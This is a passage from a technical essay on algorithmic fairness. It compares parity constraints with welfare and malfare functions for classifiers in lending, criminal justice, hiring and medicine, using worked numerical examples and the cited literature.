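| Credit score | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | Share who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30 | 25 | 80% |
| Medium | 40 | 20 | 70% |
| Low | 30 | 55 | 20% |

| Whom the bank accepts | Acceptance rate in A | Acceptance rate in B | Gap | Correct decisions out of 200 |
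|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores only | 30% | 25% | 5 points | 130 |
| High and medium scores | 70% | 45% | 25 points | 154 |
| Everyone | 100% | 100% | 0 | 103 |

Without a constraint, the bank accepts people with high and medium scores. If a regulator limits the gap to 10 points, the bank's most accurate option is to accept only people with high scores. The acceptance rate falls from 70% to 30% in A and from 45% to 25% in B, and the bank makes 24 more mistakes. Both groups also lose if we count only loans to people who would repay, which fall from 52 to 24 in A and from 34 to 20 in B.

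This result is partly due to the single cut-off. If the bank could treat the groups differently, it would meet the limit by refusing 15 people with medium scores in A. The rates would then be 55% and 45%, so B would neither lose nor gain.

Hu and Chen tested their claim on the Adult dataset, with women and men as the groups. They varied ε and tracked how many people in each group the classifier labelled as high earners. The constraint stopped affecting the classifier at about ε = 0.175. As the constraint tightened below that value, the groups' welfare rose at some points and fell at others, and some of the "fairer" classifiers were Pareto-dominated by less fair ones. The paper shows the size of the losses only in plots. Its method for calculating group welfare also repeats the mistake about the margin, so the curves may not match the classifier's actual predictions.

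*Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (2025) reports a more recent experiment on Adult, in which people change their behaviour in response to a classifier. The constraint limits how much groups can differ in the desirable effort that the classifier encourages. As the limit loosened, accuracy and total welfare generally improved. Some improvement is almost guaranteed when the designer is maximising welfare, since loosening a constraint can't lower the maximum. The rate of improvement is more informative. In one set of tests, welfare rapidly approached its unconstrained level, so a moderately loose limit reduced welfare only slightly.

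### When the regulator misjudges what people want

*Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019) studies a revenue-maximising bank that can use group membership. A regulator requires the bank to give both groups the same average utility, but has to guess what loans are worth to people. This requirement is again demographic parity if every loan is worth 1, and it is equal opportunity if only loans to people who repay have any value and each group's highest possible average utility is scaled to 1.

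A wrong guess can hurt the disadvantaged group. Here is their example, scaled up to 84 applicants per group.

- Group A has three types of applicant, 28 of each, who repay with probabilities of 3/4, 3/4 and 1/4.
- Group B has 28 applicants who always repay and 56 who never do.
- The bank gains 1 from each repaid loan and loses 2 from each default, so it lends to anyone whose chance of repaying is above 2/3. It makes 56 loans in A and 28 in B.

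Suppose everyone values a loan equally, so that B is the disadvantaged group, but the regulator imposes equal opportunity. All 28 good borrowers in B already get loans, compared with 42 of the 49 in A, so B is the advantaged group by the regulator's measure. To raise A's rate to 100%, the bank would have to lend to A's 28 riskiest applicants and lose 35. Instead, it refuses four good borrowers in B, which costs only 4 and lowers B's rate to 6/7, the same as A's. B now has 24 loans instead of 28, and A still has 56.

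The regulator can avoid this without knowing the true utilities exactly. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the constraint never lowers the disadvantaged group's welfare if the assumed and true utilities agree on which group is disadvantaged.

1. The most revenue the bank can get from a group is a concave function of the group's assumed welfare. It peaks at the level the bank would choose without a constraint.
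2. If both groups must have the same welfare, the bank's best level lies between the two peaks. Outside that range, moving towards it would raise revenue from both groups.
3. The disadvantaged group's assumed welfare therefore rises or stays the same. The bank does this by relaxing its cut-off for that group, so everyone in it who had a loan keeps it.
4. Extra loans can't lower the group's true welfare if the people who get them don't expect to be harmed.

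If the assumed and true utilities disagree about which group is disadvantaged, the same argument applies in reverse, and the truly disadvantaged group never gains. The regulator can rule this out if it knows how far its assumed utilities might be from the true ones. For example, if each is within a factor of 1.5 of the true utility, the groups' assumed average utilities must differ by a factor of more than 1.5², or 2.25, because a smaller gap might reverse under the true utilities. This check can't be used in the lending example because equal opportunity assigns zero utility to loans that borrowers don't repay. Their true utility isn't zero, so no factor bounds the error.

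Step 4 would fail if utilities could be negative, although Ben-Porat and colleagues say that allowing this wouldn't change their results. If demographic parity led a bank to lend to people who were likely to default, and defaulting seriously harmed them, the disadvantaged group could end up worse off even though everyone agreed that it was disadvantaged. Liu and colleagues had similarly found in 2018 that parity constraints can lower a group's credit scores over time by increasing defaults.

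### Merit, inequality and power

Kasy and Abebe's objection applies even when a parity constraint leads to accurate decisions. Criteria such as predictive parity compare people of equal "merit", which in practice means whatever the decision-maker wants to predict. An employer who predicts productivity perfectly and hires everyone worth their wage satisfies predictive parity, however unequal the results are. Kasy and Abebe argue that such criteria legitimise inequality based on merit and do not account for inequality that already exists outside the algorithm or for inequality within groups.

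In one of their examples, workers are either qualified or unqualified and belong to a richer or a poorer group, with all four combinations equally common. Members of the richer group start with 1 and the others with 0, and a job adds 1. If the employer gets a subsidy for hiring from the poorer group, it hires everyone in that group and the qualified workers in the richer one. The outcomes for unqualified and qualified workers are then (1, 1) in the poorer group and (1, 2) in the richer one, with a variance of 0.19. This policy fails predictive parity because only half of those hired from the poorer group are qualified. Without the subsidy, the employer hires only qualified workers and satisfies predictive parity, but the outcomes are (0, 1) and (1, 2), and the variance rises to 0.5.

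Ending the subsidy in this example also cuts the number of jobs. In Kasy and Abebe's other two examples, the fairer policy also gives fewer people the favourable decision. But the conflict doesn't depend on this. If the employer gave both remaining jobs to the poorer group, everyone would have 1.

Kasy and Abebe also estimated how COMPAS scores affect time in jail, counting scores above 4 as high. They compared the actual scores with two hypothetical alternatives. One lowers Black defendants' scores by one point and raises white defendants' by one point, and the other predicts reoffending perfectly.

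| | Adjusted scores | Actual scores | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| High scorers who reoffend (Black, white) | 67%, 55% | 64%, 60% | 100%, 100% |
| Defendants with high scores (Black, white) | 49%, 47% | 59%, 35% | 52%, 40% |
| Average days in jail (Black, white) | 49.1, 36.9 | 53.0, 29.5 | 65.9, 42.9 |
| Racial gap in days | 12.2 | 23.5 | 23.0 |
| Interquartile range in days | 23.8 | 25.0 | 59.9 |

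Predictive parity improves from left to right, and the spread of jail time among all defendants increases. The racial gap nearly doubles between the first two columns, then barely changes. About two thirds of the difference between those columns comes from white defendants spending longer in jail under the adjusted scores, so someone who opposes levelling down may not prefer those scores. The estimates assume that scores vary as if by chance among defendants with the same recorded features, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

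The adjusted scores do better on demographic parity because they give the two groups almost the same share of high scores. The experiment is therefore evidence against predictive parity. Kasy and Abebe acknowledge that some measures of disparity don't refer to merit.

Another concern is who chooses the algorithm's objective. A parity constraint leaves that choice to the bank or court using the algorithm, and only limits how it pursues the objective. A welfare function would change the objective, but someone would still have to choose the function and decide whose outcomes to include.

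### Replies on behalf of parity

The Pareto argument assumes that present welfare is what matters. Hu and Chen themselves accept that a utilitarian calculation leaves out some reasons to limit inequality. For example, a constraint can change what the decision-maker does next. Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds shifts the burden of poor predictions to the decision-maker, which gives it a reason to improve them. In the example with a single cut-off, the bank makes 24 fewer correct decisions under the regulator's limit, and it could try to recover them by finding better evidence of who will repay. Defenders of such constraints still have to show that these benefits occur. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) observe that researchers often neglect the moral justification for enforcing a particular metric.

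Biased labels are another reason to compare rates. Suppose 50 of 100 people in each group would repay, but the bank's records wrongly list 10 of the good borrowers in group B as defaulters. A classifier that fits the records perfectly accepts 50 people in A and 40 in B. It makes no mistakes according to those records, so it satisfies equalized odds, and the benefit function of Speicher and colleagues assigns everyone a benefit of 1. Only the acceptance rates differ between the groups. This supports demographic parity but not equal error rates, which depend on the same faulty labels.

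Welfare can also be highest under a policy that many people would call discriminatory. In an example from Liang and Lu, a hospital knows only which of two equally large groups each patient belongs to. Suppose 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 need treatment, and a patient's utility is 1 if the decision is right and 0 if it is wrong. Welfare is highest when the hospital treats everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0, which gives each group an average utility of 0.8. But the 20% of group 0 who need treatment never get it, while everyone in group 1 who needs it does.

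Equalized odds would require the hospital to treat both groups at the same rate, which lowers average utility to 0.5. Liang and Lu note that relaxing the constraint doesn't remove the disagreement, because the welfare-maximising policy has the largest possible gap between the groups. But a looser constraint lowers utility less. If the hospital could treat group 1 at a rate 50 percentage points higher than group 0's, average utility could reach 0.65.

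Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear relationship with what happens to people. This criticism applies to both sides. Hu and Chen measure welfare as an acceptance rate, which doesn't show whether the loans helped people.

### When maximising welfare leads to parity

Liang and Lu prove that maximising accuracy under any of the usual parity constraints leads to different choices from maximising welfare in some populations. The choices can still agree in others. For example, if 80% of both groups needed treatment, treating everyone would maximise welfare and satisfy equalized odds.

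Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024), in *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, work out when the two approaches agree for welfare functions that sum utilities raised to the power p. The decision-maker gives a fixed number of places to the people whose selection adds most to welfare. Suppose one place is left. Selection would raise the utility of the next candidate in the better-off group from 4 to 9, and that of the next candidate in the worse-off group from 1 to 4. At p = 1 the place goes to the better-off candidate, who would gain 5, compared with 3 for the worse-off candidate. At p = 1/2 they tie, because each would add 1 to the sum of square roots. At lower values of p the place goes to the worse-off candidate. Demographic parity maximises welfare only if such a tie occurs at the point where both groups have the same selection rate.

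Chen and colleagues apply this to three hypothetical situations. In one, members of the protected group start out worse off and tend to gain somewhat less from selection. With places for 60% of the population, parity is optimal at p ≈ 0.17. At p = 0, the proportional fairness that engineers often use, welfare is highest when the protected group has the higher selection rate, so by that standard demographic parity does too little for the group. But if selection would harm a third of the group, for example through a mortgage they can't repay, and there are places for 80% of the population, parity is not optimal at any value of p.

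Equal opportunity is often a weaker requirement than demographic parity. Suppose 65% of the majority and 50% of the protected group are qualified, and there are places for a quarter of the population. Equal opportunity then leads to selection rates of about 27% and 21%, compared with 25% for both under demographic parity. If there are exactly as many places as qualified people, equal opportunity holds only when the decision-maker selects every qualified person and nobody else. Chen and colleagues conclude that equal opportunity requires nothing beyond accuracy in that case.

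That conclusion depends on the assumption that the decision-maker always selects qualified people before unqualified ones within each group. Real classifiers make mistakes, and error-rate criteria compare those mistakes across groups, so equal opportunity can still matter when there are as many places as qualified people.

Chen and colleagues analyze only two groups and leave the case of many groups to future research. However, a paper in the workshop volume *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024) says they showed how a suitable exponent can produce a desired degree of parity across several groups at once.

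Requiring equal welfare leads to equal error rates more easily than maximising welfare does. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proves that equalized odds is equivalent to equal average utility among people with the same true label, provided that the utility of each outcome does not depend on the group and that the decision affects the utility of people with either label. Among people who would repay, for example, average utility then depends only on the acceptance rate, so equal utilities require equal rates. Without the first condition, the equivalence can fail. If a loan were worth twice as much to members of group B as to members of group A, and a refusal were worth 0 to everyone, equal utility would require B's acceptance rate to be half of A's. A planner maximising total utility would instead give B priority.

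Liang and Lu propose a framework that includes both approaches. The designer maximises a function of accuracy minus a penalty for differences between groups. An infinite penalty for any violation gives a parity constraint, while a penalty for the spread of the groups' utilities gives a welfare function. Intermediate penalties are possible, but Liang and Lu don't recommend a particular one.

### Laws and standards

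As of late 2026, no law, regulator or technical standard appears to use a welfare function to evaluate classifiers. The best-known numerical tests compare rates. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission audits comparing selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The EU's AI Act requires checks of training data for bias but doesn't prescribe a formula.

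The legal tests are also looser than the constraints in Hu and Chen's theorem. The 80% rule tolerates some difference between groups, and under US employment law, an employer that fails it can still defend a selection method as necessary for the job. Neither the rule nor this defense requires a designer to prefer the smallest possible gap.

Governments use welfare weights in other areas. The UK Treasury's Green Book, for example, has allowed officials to give extra weight to benefits for poorer people when they assess public spending. Kasy and Abebe describe how an auditor could assess an algorithm in a similar way. The auditor would choose an outcome such as income or time in jail, a measure of welfare or inequality, and a population, then estimate how the algorithm's decisions affect that outcome for different people. Estimating these effects requires an experiment or a credible substitute.

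## Where the utility numbers come from

To measure how a classifier affects welfare, an auditor needs a number for how good or bad each decision is for the person who receives it. The axioms only determine how to combine these numbers, and in most papers the researchers choose the values without asking anyone affected. A wrong guess can cause harm, as Ben-Porat and colleagues showed with a regulator whose constraint hurt the disadvantaged group.

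### The numbers in use

The table compares the benefits Speicher and colleagues use for their inequality index, the benefits Heidari and colleagues use for welfare on COMPAS, the numbers used in three parity criteria, and the losses Cousins uses for malfare. "Loan" stands for any favourable decision.

| Measure | Deserved loan | Correct refusal | Undeserved loan | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
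| Inequality index | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Welfare on COMPAS | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Equal accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Demographic parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Equal opportunity | 1 | not counted | not counted | 0 |
| Malfare, error count (lower is better) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Malfare, hinge loss (lower is better) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 or more | 1 or more |

Parity criteria may look as if they avoid assigning utilities, but *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows that they are special cases of average utility.

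Neither Speicher and colleagues nor Heidari and colleagues justify the size of their numbers. Speicher and colleagues say the values could differ and should depend on context. They also allow a benefit to reflect the good of society instead of the person's own preferences, which could make an undeserved release from jail the worst outcome instead of the best. Heidari and colleagues require only that the outcomes rank, from worst to best, as a wrongful refusal, a correct refusal, a deserved loan and an undeserved loan, though the middle two may tie. This excludes the numbers for equal accuracy and demographic parity, but it allows 1.5, 2 or 100 for an undeserved loan.

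These benefits measure what people get relative to what they should get according to their labels, not how well off they are. Someone who is correctly refused a loan has a benefit of 1 and someone who is wrongly refused has a benefit of 0, although neither has a loan. If a loan is worth the same to everyone, the demographic parity numbers measure welfare better.

### How the choice changes the ranking

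Suppose three classifiers each decide on ten loan applicants. The first wrongly refuses one person, the second wrongly refuses two, and the third wrongly approves four. They make no other mistakes. The table shows the generalized entropy of each classifier at α = 2, where lower is fairer.

| Value of an undeserved loan | One wrongful refusal | Two wrongful refusals | Four undeserved loans |
|---|---|---|---|
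| 2 | 0.056 | 0.125 | 0.061 |
| 1.5 | 0.056 | 0.125 | 0.021 |
| 0 | 0.056 | 0.125 | 0.333 |

Four undeserved loans are fairer than two wrongful refusals if each undeserved loan is worth 2, but less fair if only correct predictions count as a benefit. Lowering the value of an undeserved loan from 2 to 1.5 also makes four of them fairer than one wrongful refusal, instead of less fair.

Welfare functions have the same problem. At p = 1/2, the power mean is 0.64 with two wrongful refusals. With four undeserved loans, it is 1.36 if each loan has a utility of 2 and 0.36 if each has a utility of 0. The right utility depends on how the decision affects the person. Release from jail benefits even a defendant who will reoffend, but a loan can ruin a borrower who can't repay it.

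### Does the training loss measure harm?

Using malfare avoids converting losses into utilities, but choosing a loss still requires a judgment about how bad each outcome is. A loss that counts errors, for example, gives an undeserved loan the same weight as a wrongful refusal.

The losses that algorithms minimise in training are even worse measures of harm, because they depend on the classifier's score as well as its decision. Here are four applicants who would all repay. The bank lends to those with a score above zero.

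| Score | Decision | Error count | Hinge loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Loan | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | Loan | 0 | 0.8 | 0.60 |
| −0.1 | Refusal | 1 | 1.1 | 0.74 |
| −3 | Refusal | 1 | 4 | 3.05 |

The two refused applicants are in the same position, but one has about four times the loss of the other, so average losses can mislead. Suppose that 70% of the good borrowers in group A score 3 and the rest score −3, while all the good borrowers in group B score −0.1. The average hinge loss is 1.2 in A and 1.1 in B, so A counts as worse off, although the bank refuses only 30% of A's good borrowers and all of B's. Log loss gives the same ranking, with averages of 0.95 and 0.74.

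Cousins uses the hinge loss as a stand-in for the error count, which is usually too hard to minimise directly. He also measured the error rates of the models from his main Adult experiment. These results were noisier, but error rates in the high-risk groups still generally fell as p rose, which is some evidence that the hinge loss tracks errors. The experiment can't test whether errors are a good measure of harm, because the Adult data come from the 1994 US census and nobody in them gained or lost anything from a prediction.

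Errors are a better measure of harm when people want the system to classify them correctly. Cousins's examples include facial recognition, where mistakes can make a product unusable or lead to a false arrest, though these two mistakes are not equally bad. Log loss makes most sense when people see the probability itself, since a doctor who reads "1% risk" for a patient who is ill may be more badly misled than one who reads "40%".

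Cousins's reweighting by class balance, which determined the groups that malfare helped on Adult, makes another assumption about harm. It divides a group's error rate by its share of high earners, which gives the group's false negative rate plus its number of false positives per high earner. Suppose two groups of 100 people have 12 and 25 high earners, and the classifier overlooks six high earners in each. The reweighted risks are 0.5 and 0.24, the shares of high earners it overlooks. If the classifier instead labels six low earners in each group as high earners, the reweighted risks are the same, but the false positive rates are 6.8% and 8%. The group with the lower false positive rate therefore counts as about twice as badly off. The reweighting makes sense if the harm falls on overlooked high earners, and is hard to justify otherwise.

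### People or groups

Heidari and colleagues add up the utilities of individuals, while Cousins first averages the losses within each group. Averaging first hides inequality within groups, which can change which classifier is better. Here are two classifiers for two groups of four people, where an undeserved loan has a utility of 2 and p = 1/2.

| | Benefits in group A | Benefits in group B | Power mean of group averages | Power mean of individuals |
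|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier X | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Classifier Y | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

Averaging within groups favours X, which makes four mistakes, over Y, which makes one.

There are also good reasons to use groups. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* compares group averages to find systematic differences, and a single person's bad luck isn't systematic. Malfare also needs groups if the loss is an error count, because each individual's loss is then 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a power doesn't change it, so malfare computed over individuals ranks models by their total number of mistakes for every p.

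A designer who measures welfare by group has to decide how much weight to give each group. Suppose group A is 90% of the population and group B is 10%. One model has error rates of 0.10 for A and 0.40 for B, and another has 0.16 for A and 0.20 for B. With population weights, malfare at p = 2 is 0.158 for the first model and 0.164 for the second, so the first is slightly better. With equal weights it is 0.292 and 0.181, so the second is better. Cousins's theory allows both population weights, which treat individuals as having the claim to fair treatment, and equal weights, which give that claim to groups.

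### Who is left out

A measure based on decision subjects leaves out everyone else. Heidari and colleagues contrast their approach with "immediate utility", which Corbett-Davies and colleagues proposed in 2017. It counts the crimes that detention prevents and subtracts the cost of detaining people. This measure includes the public's interests but leaves out the defendant's, except for any that the cost of detention covers.

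*First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) measures the decision-maker's utility separately from that of the people it decides about. On a German credit dataset, a lender that used a different rule for each group could maximize the worst-off group's utility and keep about 98% of its own maximum utility. Making the groups' utilities equal left it with less than 75%. A measure that covers only applicants would not show this difference. The framework leaves out third parties, such as victims of crime or a borrower's family.

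An employer's data also omits people who never apply, including those put off by its use of AI in hiring. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite a survey in which about two thirds of Americans said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that uses AI to help make hiring decisions.

Sometimes it isn't clear whose utility the numbers describe. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) gives a medical false positive a small negative value because it rarely costs the facility or the clinician much. Its example of such a cost is a malpractice suit over unnecessary exploratory surgery, but the patient who had the surgery would probably assign the false positive a different value.

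### Desert, rights and procedure

All these measures follow welfarism, the view that only people's levels of wellbeing matter in ranking options. Two classifiers that produce the same list of benefits get the same score, however they reached their decisions. Critics object that this omits at least three things that matter to fairness.

The benefit functions are meant to account for desert through the label, since Speicher and colleagues assume that the true label is what a person deserves. But a label usually records or predicts an event. Someone who would default because of an illness doesn't obviously deserve to be refused a loan, and a defendant hasn't yet committed the crime that the label refers to.

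Rights are another consideration. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts certain decisions made solely by automated systems, and even an accurate system can breach it. A third consideration is procedure, since people may think they are owed a hearing or an explanation even if it wouldn't change the result.

Welfarists have a strong reply. It starts with two hiring systems that leave everyone equally well off, but only one of them lets rejected applicants appeal.

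1. Someone who values the right to appeal for its own sake ranks the system with appeals higher.
2. If the right has more than negligible value, that system should still rank higher after everyone under it loses a tiny amount of wellbeing.
3. Everyone is then better off under the system that ranks lower.

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) states the general theorem that, under standard conditions, a ranking of options must follow some function of people's utilities, and other information can only break ties. One of these conditions is that an option is better if it is better for everyone. A defender of rights can reject this condition, which seems reasonable if the gain to each person is trivial.

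Welfarists can also argue that if people care about procedure, their utilities should include it. Wang and colleagues found that job seekers do care. They asked 1,919 people in the United States to choose between pairs of hiring systems with randomly varied features. Cutting the share of qualified applicants wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% made people 28.5 percentage points more likely to choose a system. Involving a human in the decision added 27.2 points, and a right to appeal added 15.6.

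Appeals didn't matter more to people when the system made more mistakes, at least for error rates between 10% and 30%. This suggests that people don't value appeals only as a way to correct mistakes. It doesn't prove that they value appeals for their own sake, because participants weren't told how well the appeals worked. The effects also don't show how many extra errors people would accept in return for a human decision.

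Utilities that reflect how a decision was made would require different benefit functions, because the current ones depend only on the label and the prediction. *When is using AI the rational choice?* defines its utilities as independent of the decision procedure. Including procedure would also raise the question of which preferences should count. If utility includes everything people care about, it includes a bigot's pleasure at seeing others refused. Harsanyi excluded such malicious preferences, but doing so requires a moral judgement that doesn't come from the utilities.

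### Can we measure the numbers?

Social scientists consider a measure of something they can't observe directly reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Jacobs and Wallach brought this distinction into fairness research in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). By this standard, most of the numbers above are untested assumptions. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) notes that, with a few exceptions, current studies combine real data with simulated behaviour. Gupta and colleagues call for measuring utilities empirically, but set them as constants in their own experiments. They found similar patterns when they assumed that women gain more than men from a loan they repay. These patterns concern whether some randomness in decisions improves the available trade-offs, so they don't show that the best policy stays the same.

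A survey on a related question shows how hard measurement would be. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 people in the UK how important it is to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting points on a 0-to-10 scale. The step from 2 to 3 was fixed at 100, and the median answer for the step from 9 to 10 was 49. The answers fit a power-mean welfare function with p = 0.52.

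That estimate varied with how much sense respondents said the questions made. It was 1.10, which implies no priority for the worse off, among the 21% who said the questions made no sense at all, and 0.39 among the 27% who said they made complete sense. Results also depended on the method, as Cooper and colleagues found when they asked people to choose between gambles instead. With the value of moving from 2 to 4 set at 100, moving from 8 to 10 was worth between about 2 and 13 in their study, but more than 50 in Layard and Oparina's.

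Layard and Oparina assume that the points on the scale are equally spaced, which is also a problem for validity. If respondents think that going from 2 to 3 improves someone's life more than going from 9 to 10, they will give the first change more weight even if they don't favour the worse off. Layard and Oparina cite evidence that people's answers are about equally consistent at every point on the scale, but this doesn't show that the steps are the same size.

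Neither survey supplies the four numbers that a benefit function needs. Wang and colleagues asked about wrongful rejections but not about hiring unqualified people, and Layard and Oparina didn't ask about classifiers. *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms* (2025) uses COMPAS to show that the choice of utility functions and weights changes how a predictor scores, but leaves collecting human judgements to future work.

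A designer can report how far the utility numbers could move before a ranking changes. With ten applicants, four undeserved loans are fairer than two wrongful refusals if each undeserved loan is worth between 0.28 and 2.72, so Speicher et al. and Heidari et al. would agree on this comparison. Four undeserved loans are fairer than one wrongful refusal only if each loan is worth between 0.47 and 1.93, so they would disagree on that comparison.

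## How much priority the worst-off group should get

A designer who has settled on utility numbers and accepts the standard axioms still has to choose p. The axioms allow any p up to 1 for welfare and any p from 1 upwards for malfare. The measure is the plain average at p = 1, and only the worst-off group counts at the other extreme of each range.

### What the exponent does

If M is the power mean of the groups' utilities, then M^p = Σ wᵢuᵢ^p. Differentiating both sides gives the rate at which welfare rises when group i gains a little:

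∂M/∂uᵢ = wᵢ × (M/uᵢ)^(1 − p)

At p = 1, each group counts for its weight. When p is below 1, a group whose utility is below M counts for more than its weight, and a group above M counts for less. The formula also covers malfare, where p is above 1 and groups with risks above M count for more than their weight.

Suppose a bank lends to 20% of the good borrowers in group A and 80% of those in group B. The groups are equally large, and each group's utility is its percentage.

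| p | Welfare | Rise per point gained by A | Rise per point gained by B | Points for B that match one point for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 45% | 0.75 | 0.38 | 2 |
| 0 | 40% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 |
| −1 | 32% | 1.28 | 0.08 | 16 |
| −2 | 27% | 1.29 | 0.02 | 64 |
| towards −∞ | 20% | 1.00 | 0 | no number is enough |

The last column is 4^(1 − p), because B's utility is four times A's. If the utilities were accuracies of 60% and 90%, the ratio would be only 1.5, and at p = 0 a one-point gain for the worse-off group would count as much as a 1.5-point gain for the other. The same p can therefore give the worse-off group strong priority in one application and very little in another.

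Group size also affects how much a gain counts. If A made up only 10% of the borrowers, a point for A would count a ninth as much as a point for B at p = 1, because it would help fewer people. For the two to count equally, p would have to fall to about −0.6.

The scale on which utilities are measured can also restrict the choice of p. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* notes that, under standard conditions, every finite value of p except 1 requires utilities on a common ratio scale.

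### A weaker set of starting axioms

In *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare*, Cousins (2023) derives the power means from weaker assumptions, which makes it harder to reject the whole family by calling an axiom too strong.

The 2021 paper required that only the utility values and their total weights count. The new one splits this into two simpler conditions. Relabelling the groups along with their weights makes no difference, and neither does dividing a group into two parts with the same utility. Together these conditions imply the 2021 requirement, because if two populations have the same total weight at every level of utility, merging the groups at each level gives two lists that differ only in order.

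The transfer principle is also weakened. Under the usual version, every transfer from a better-off group to a worse-off one is acceptable up to the point where they are equal, which some people may find too radical. The weak version requires only that some transfer from the best-off group to the worst-off one, however small, does no harm. Given the other axioms, the two versions are equivalent, because a power mean with p above 1 violates both and one with p of 1 or less satisfies both.

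### Axioms that narrow the range

Cousins then proposes stronger axioms that restrict p, and concedes that fewer people will accept them. Here are four of these axioms, as they apply to welfare.

| Axiom | Requirement | Values of p it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Strict monotonicity at zero | Welfare rises when any group gains, even if another group has nothing | Above 0 |
| Strict weak transfer | Some transfer from the best-off group to the worst-off one raises welfare | Below 1 |
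| Zero barrier | Welfare falls to 0 as any group's utility falls to 0 | 0 or below |
| Finite ceiling | Welfare stays finite however much one group gains | Below 0 |

The first axiom excludes Nash welfare, the geometric mean at p = 0. Suppose two screening programs both miss every cancer in group A, but one finds 50% of the cancers in group B and the other finds 90%. The geometric mean rates them equally, at 0. Cousins calls this a form of "minority rule", because when one group's welfare is zero, no improvement for other groups counts.

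The zero barrier reflects the opposite intuition, that no gain to one group can make up for leaving another with nothing. At p = 1/2, a program with detection rates of (0, 0.9) scores 0.225 and one with (0.2, 0.2) scores 0.2, so the program that finds no cancers in group A ranks higher. Anyone who would reject such a ranking, however much the other group gains, needs p to be 0 or less.

The zero barrier and strict monotonicity at zero contradict each other for any continuous welfare function. By the zero barrier and continuity, welfare is 0 whenever one group has a utility of 0. If another group gains while that group stays at 0, welfare remains 0, but strict monotonicity at zero requires it to rise. For power means, the finite ceiling implies the zero barrier, so it also conflicts with strict monotonicity at zero. Someone who accepts the zero barrier but wants welfare to grow without limit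 as any one group gains must choose p = 0.

The strict transfer axiom reflects the intuition that moving benefit to the worst-off should improve welfare, not just leave it unchanged. It therefore excludes the plain average, which such a transfer doesn't change. Together with strict monotonicity at zero, the axiom leaves the range between 0 and 1 that Heidari and colleagues used. A stricter version, under which every transfer that narrows a gap raises welfare, also excludes the minimum, because with equal weights, going from (1, 4, 6) to (1, 5, 5) leaves the minimum at 1.

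Cousins states that the zero barrier implies the strict transfer axiom, but this is false when two groups have utility 0. If utilities are (0, 0, 3), a transfer from the third group to the first leaves the second at 0, so welfare stays at 0 for every p ≤ 0. With three or more groups, the strict transfer axiom therefore conflicts with the zero barrier too, unless the designer rules out utilities of 0.

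The zero barrier, which pulls welfare toward 0 as any group's utility approaches 0, can also be weak in practice. Suppose a group that makes up 1% of the population has a utility of 0.001 and everyone else has 0.9. At p = 0, welfare is still 0.84, and it approaches 0 only when the small group's utility is far lower. At p = −1, welfare is 0.09.

All the axioms about zero depend on what zero means. If a designer adds 1 to every benefit, as Jin and colleagues did to avoid infinite values, no group can reach 0. The conflict is then no longer visible, but the designer has still answered the moral question by choosing that scale.

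### The utility monster

The finite ceiling addresses the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1974 objection to utilitarianism. Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more utility from resources than anyone else. Maximising total utility would mean giving the monster everything.

To see how p affects this, suppose a clinic divides a budget between two groups of equal size. Each unit of money produces 1 unit of utility in group A and 100 in group B.

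| p | Share of the budget that goes to A | Share if B's rate is 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1/2 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| −1 | 91% | 99% |
| towards −∞ | 99% | 99.99% |

At p = 1/2, the value closest to what some surveys find, the monster (group B) still gets nearly all the money. At p = 0, the split doesn't depend on how efficient either group is. Below 0, A's share grows as B becomes more efficient, because B then needs less money to do well.

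The bottom rows have a drawback too. We could equally describe A as very hard to help, and at p = −1 it gets 91% of the budget because money does so little for it. Someone who rejects p = 1 because of the monster has to decide whether this allocation is any better.

For classifiers, the finite ceiling matters less than the zero barrier, because accuracies and acceptance rates can't exceed 100% anyway but can easily fall to zero for a small group.

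### The case for minimax fairness

Minimax fairness gives the worst-off group absolute priority by choosing the model whose worst-off group has the lowest risk. This spares the designer from picking a p or weighting groups by size. The designer only needs to know which group is worst off, not how much one group's gain matters compared with another's loss.

Diana, Gill and colleagues (2020) point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* that minimizing the highest group error rate is also never worse for any group than requiring equal error rates. If some model gives every group an error rate of 0.35, the minimax model's highest group error rate is at most 0.35, and some groups may have a lower one.

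Their training method is a repeated game like the one Jin and colleagues use, except that one player raises the weights of groups with high errors instead of setting a penalty for unfairness.

On COMPAS, with groups defined by race and by sex, the minimax model's highest group error was about 0.325 and its lowest about 0.295. A method that equalised errors gave every group a higher error, between 0.38 and 0.39. Part of that difference probably comes from the method and not from equality itself. Diana and colleagues note that errors can also be equalised by starting from the minimax model and adding mistakes for the groups that are doing better, which would leave every group near 0.325. The reported errors are for the training data only.

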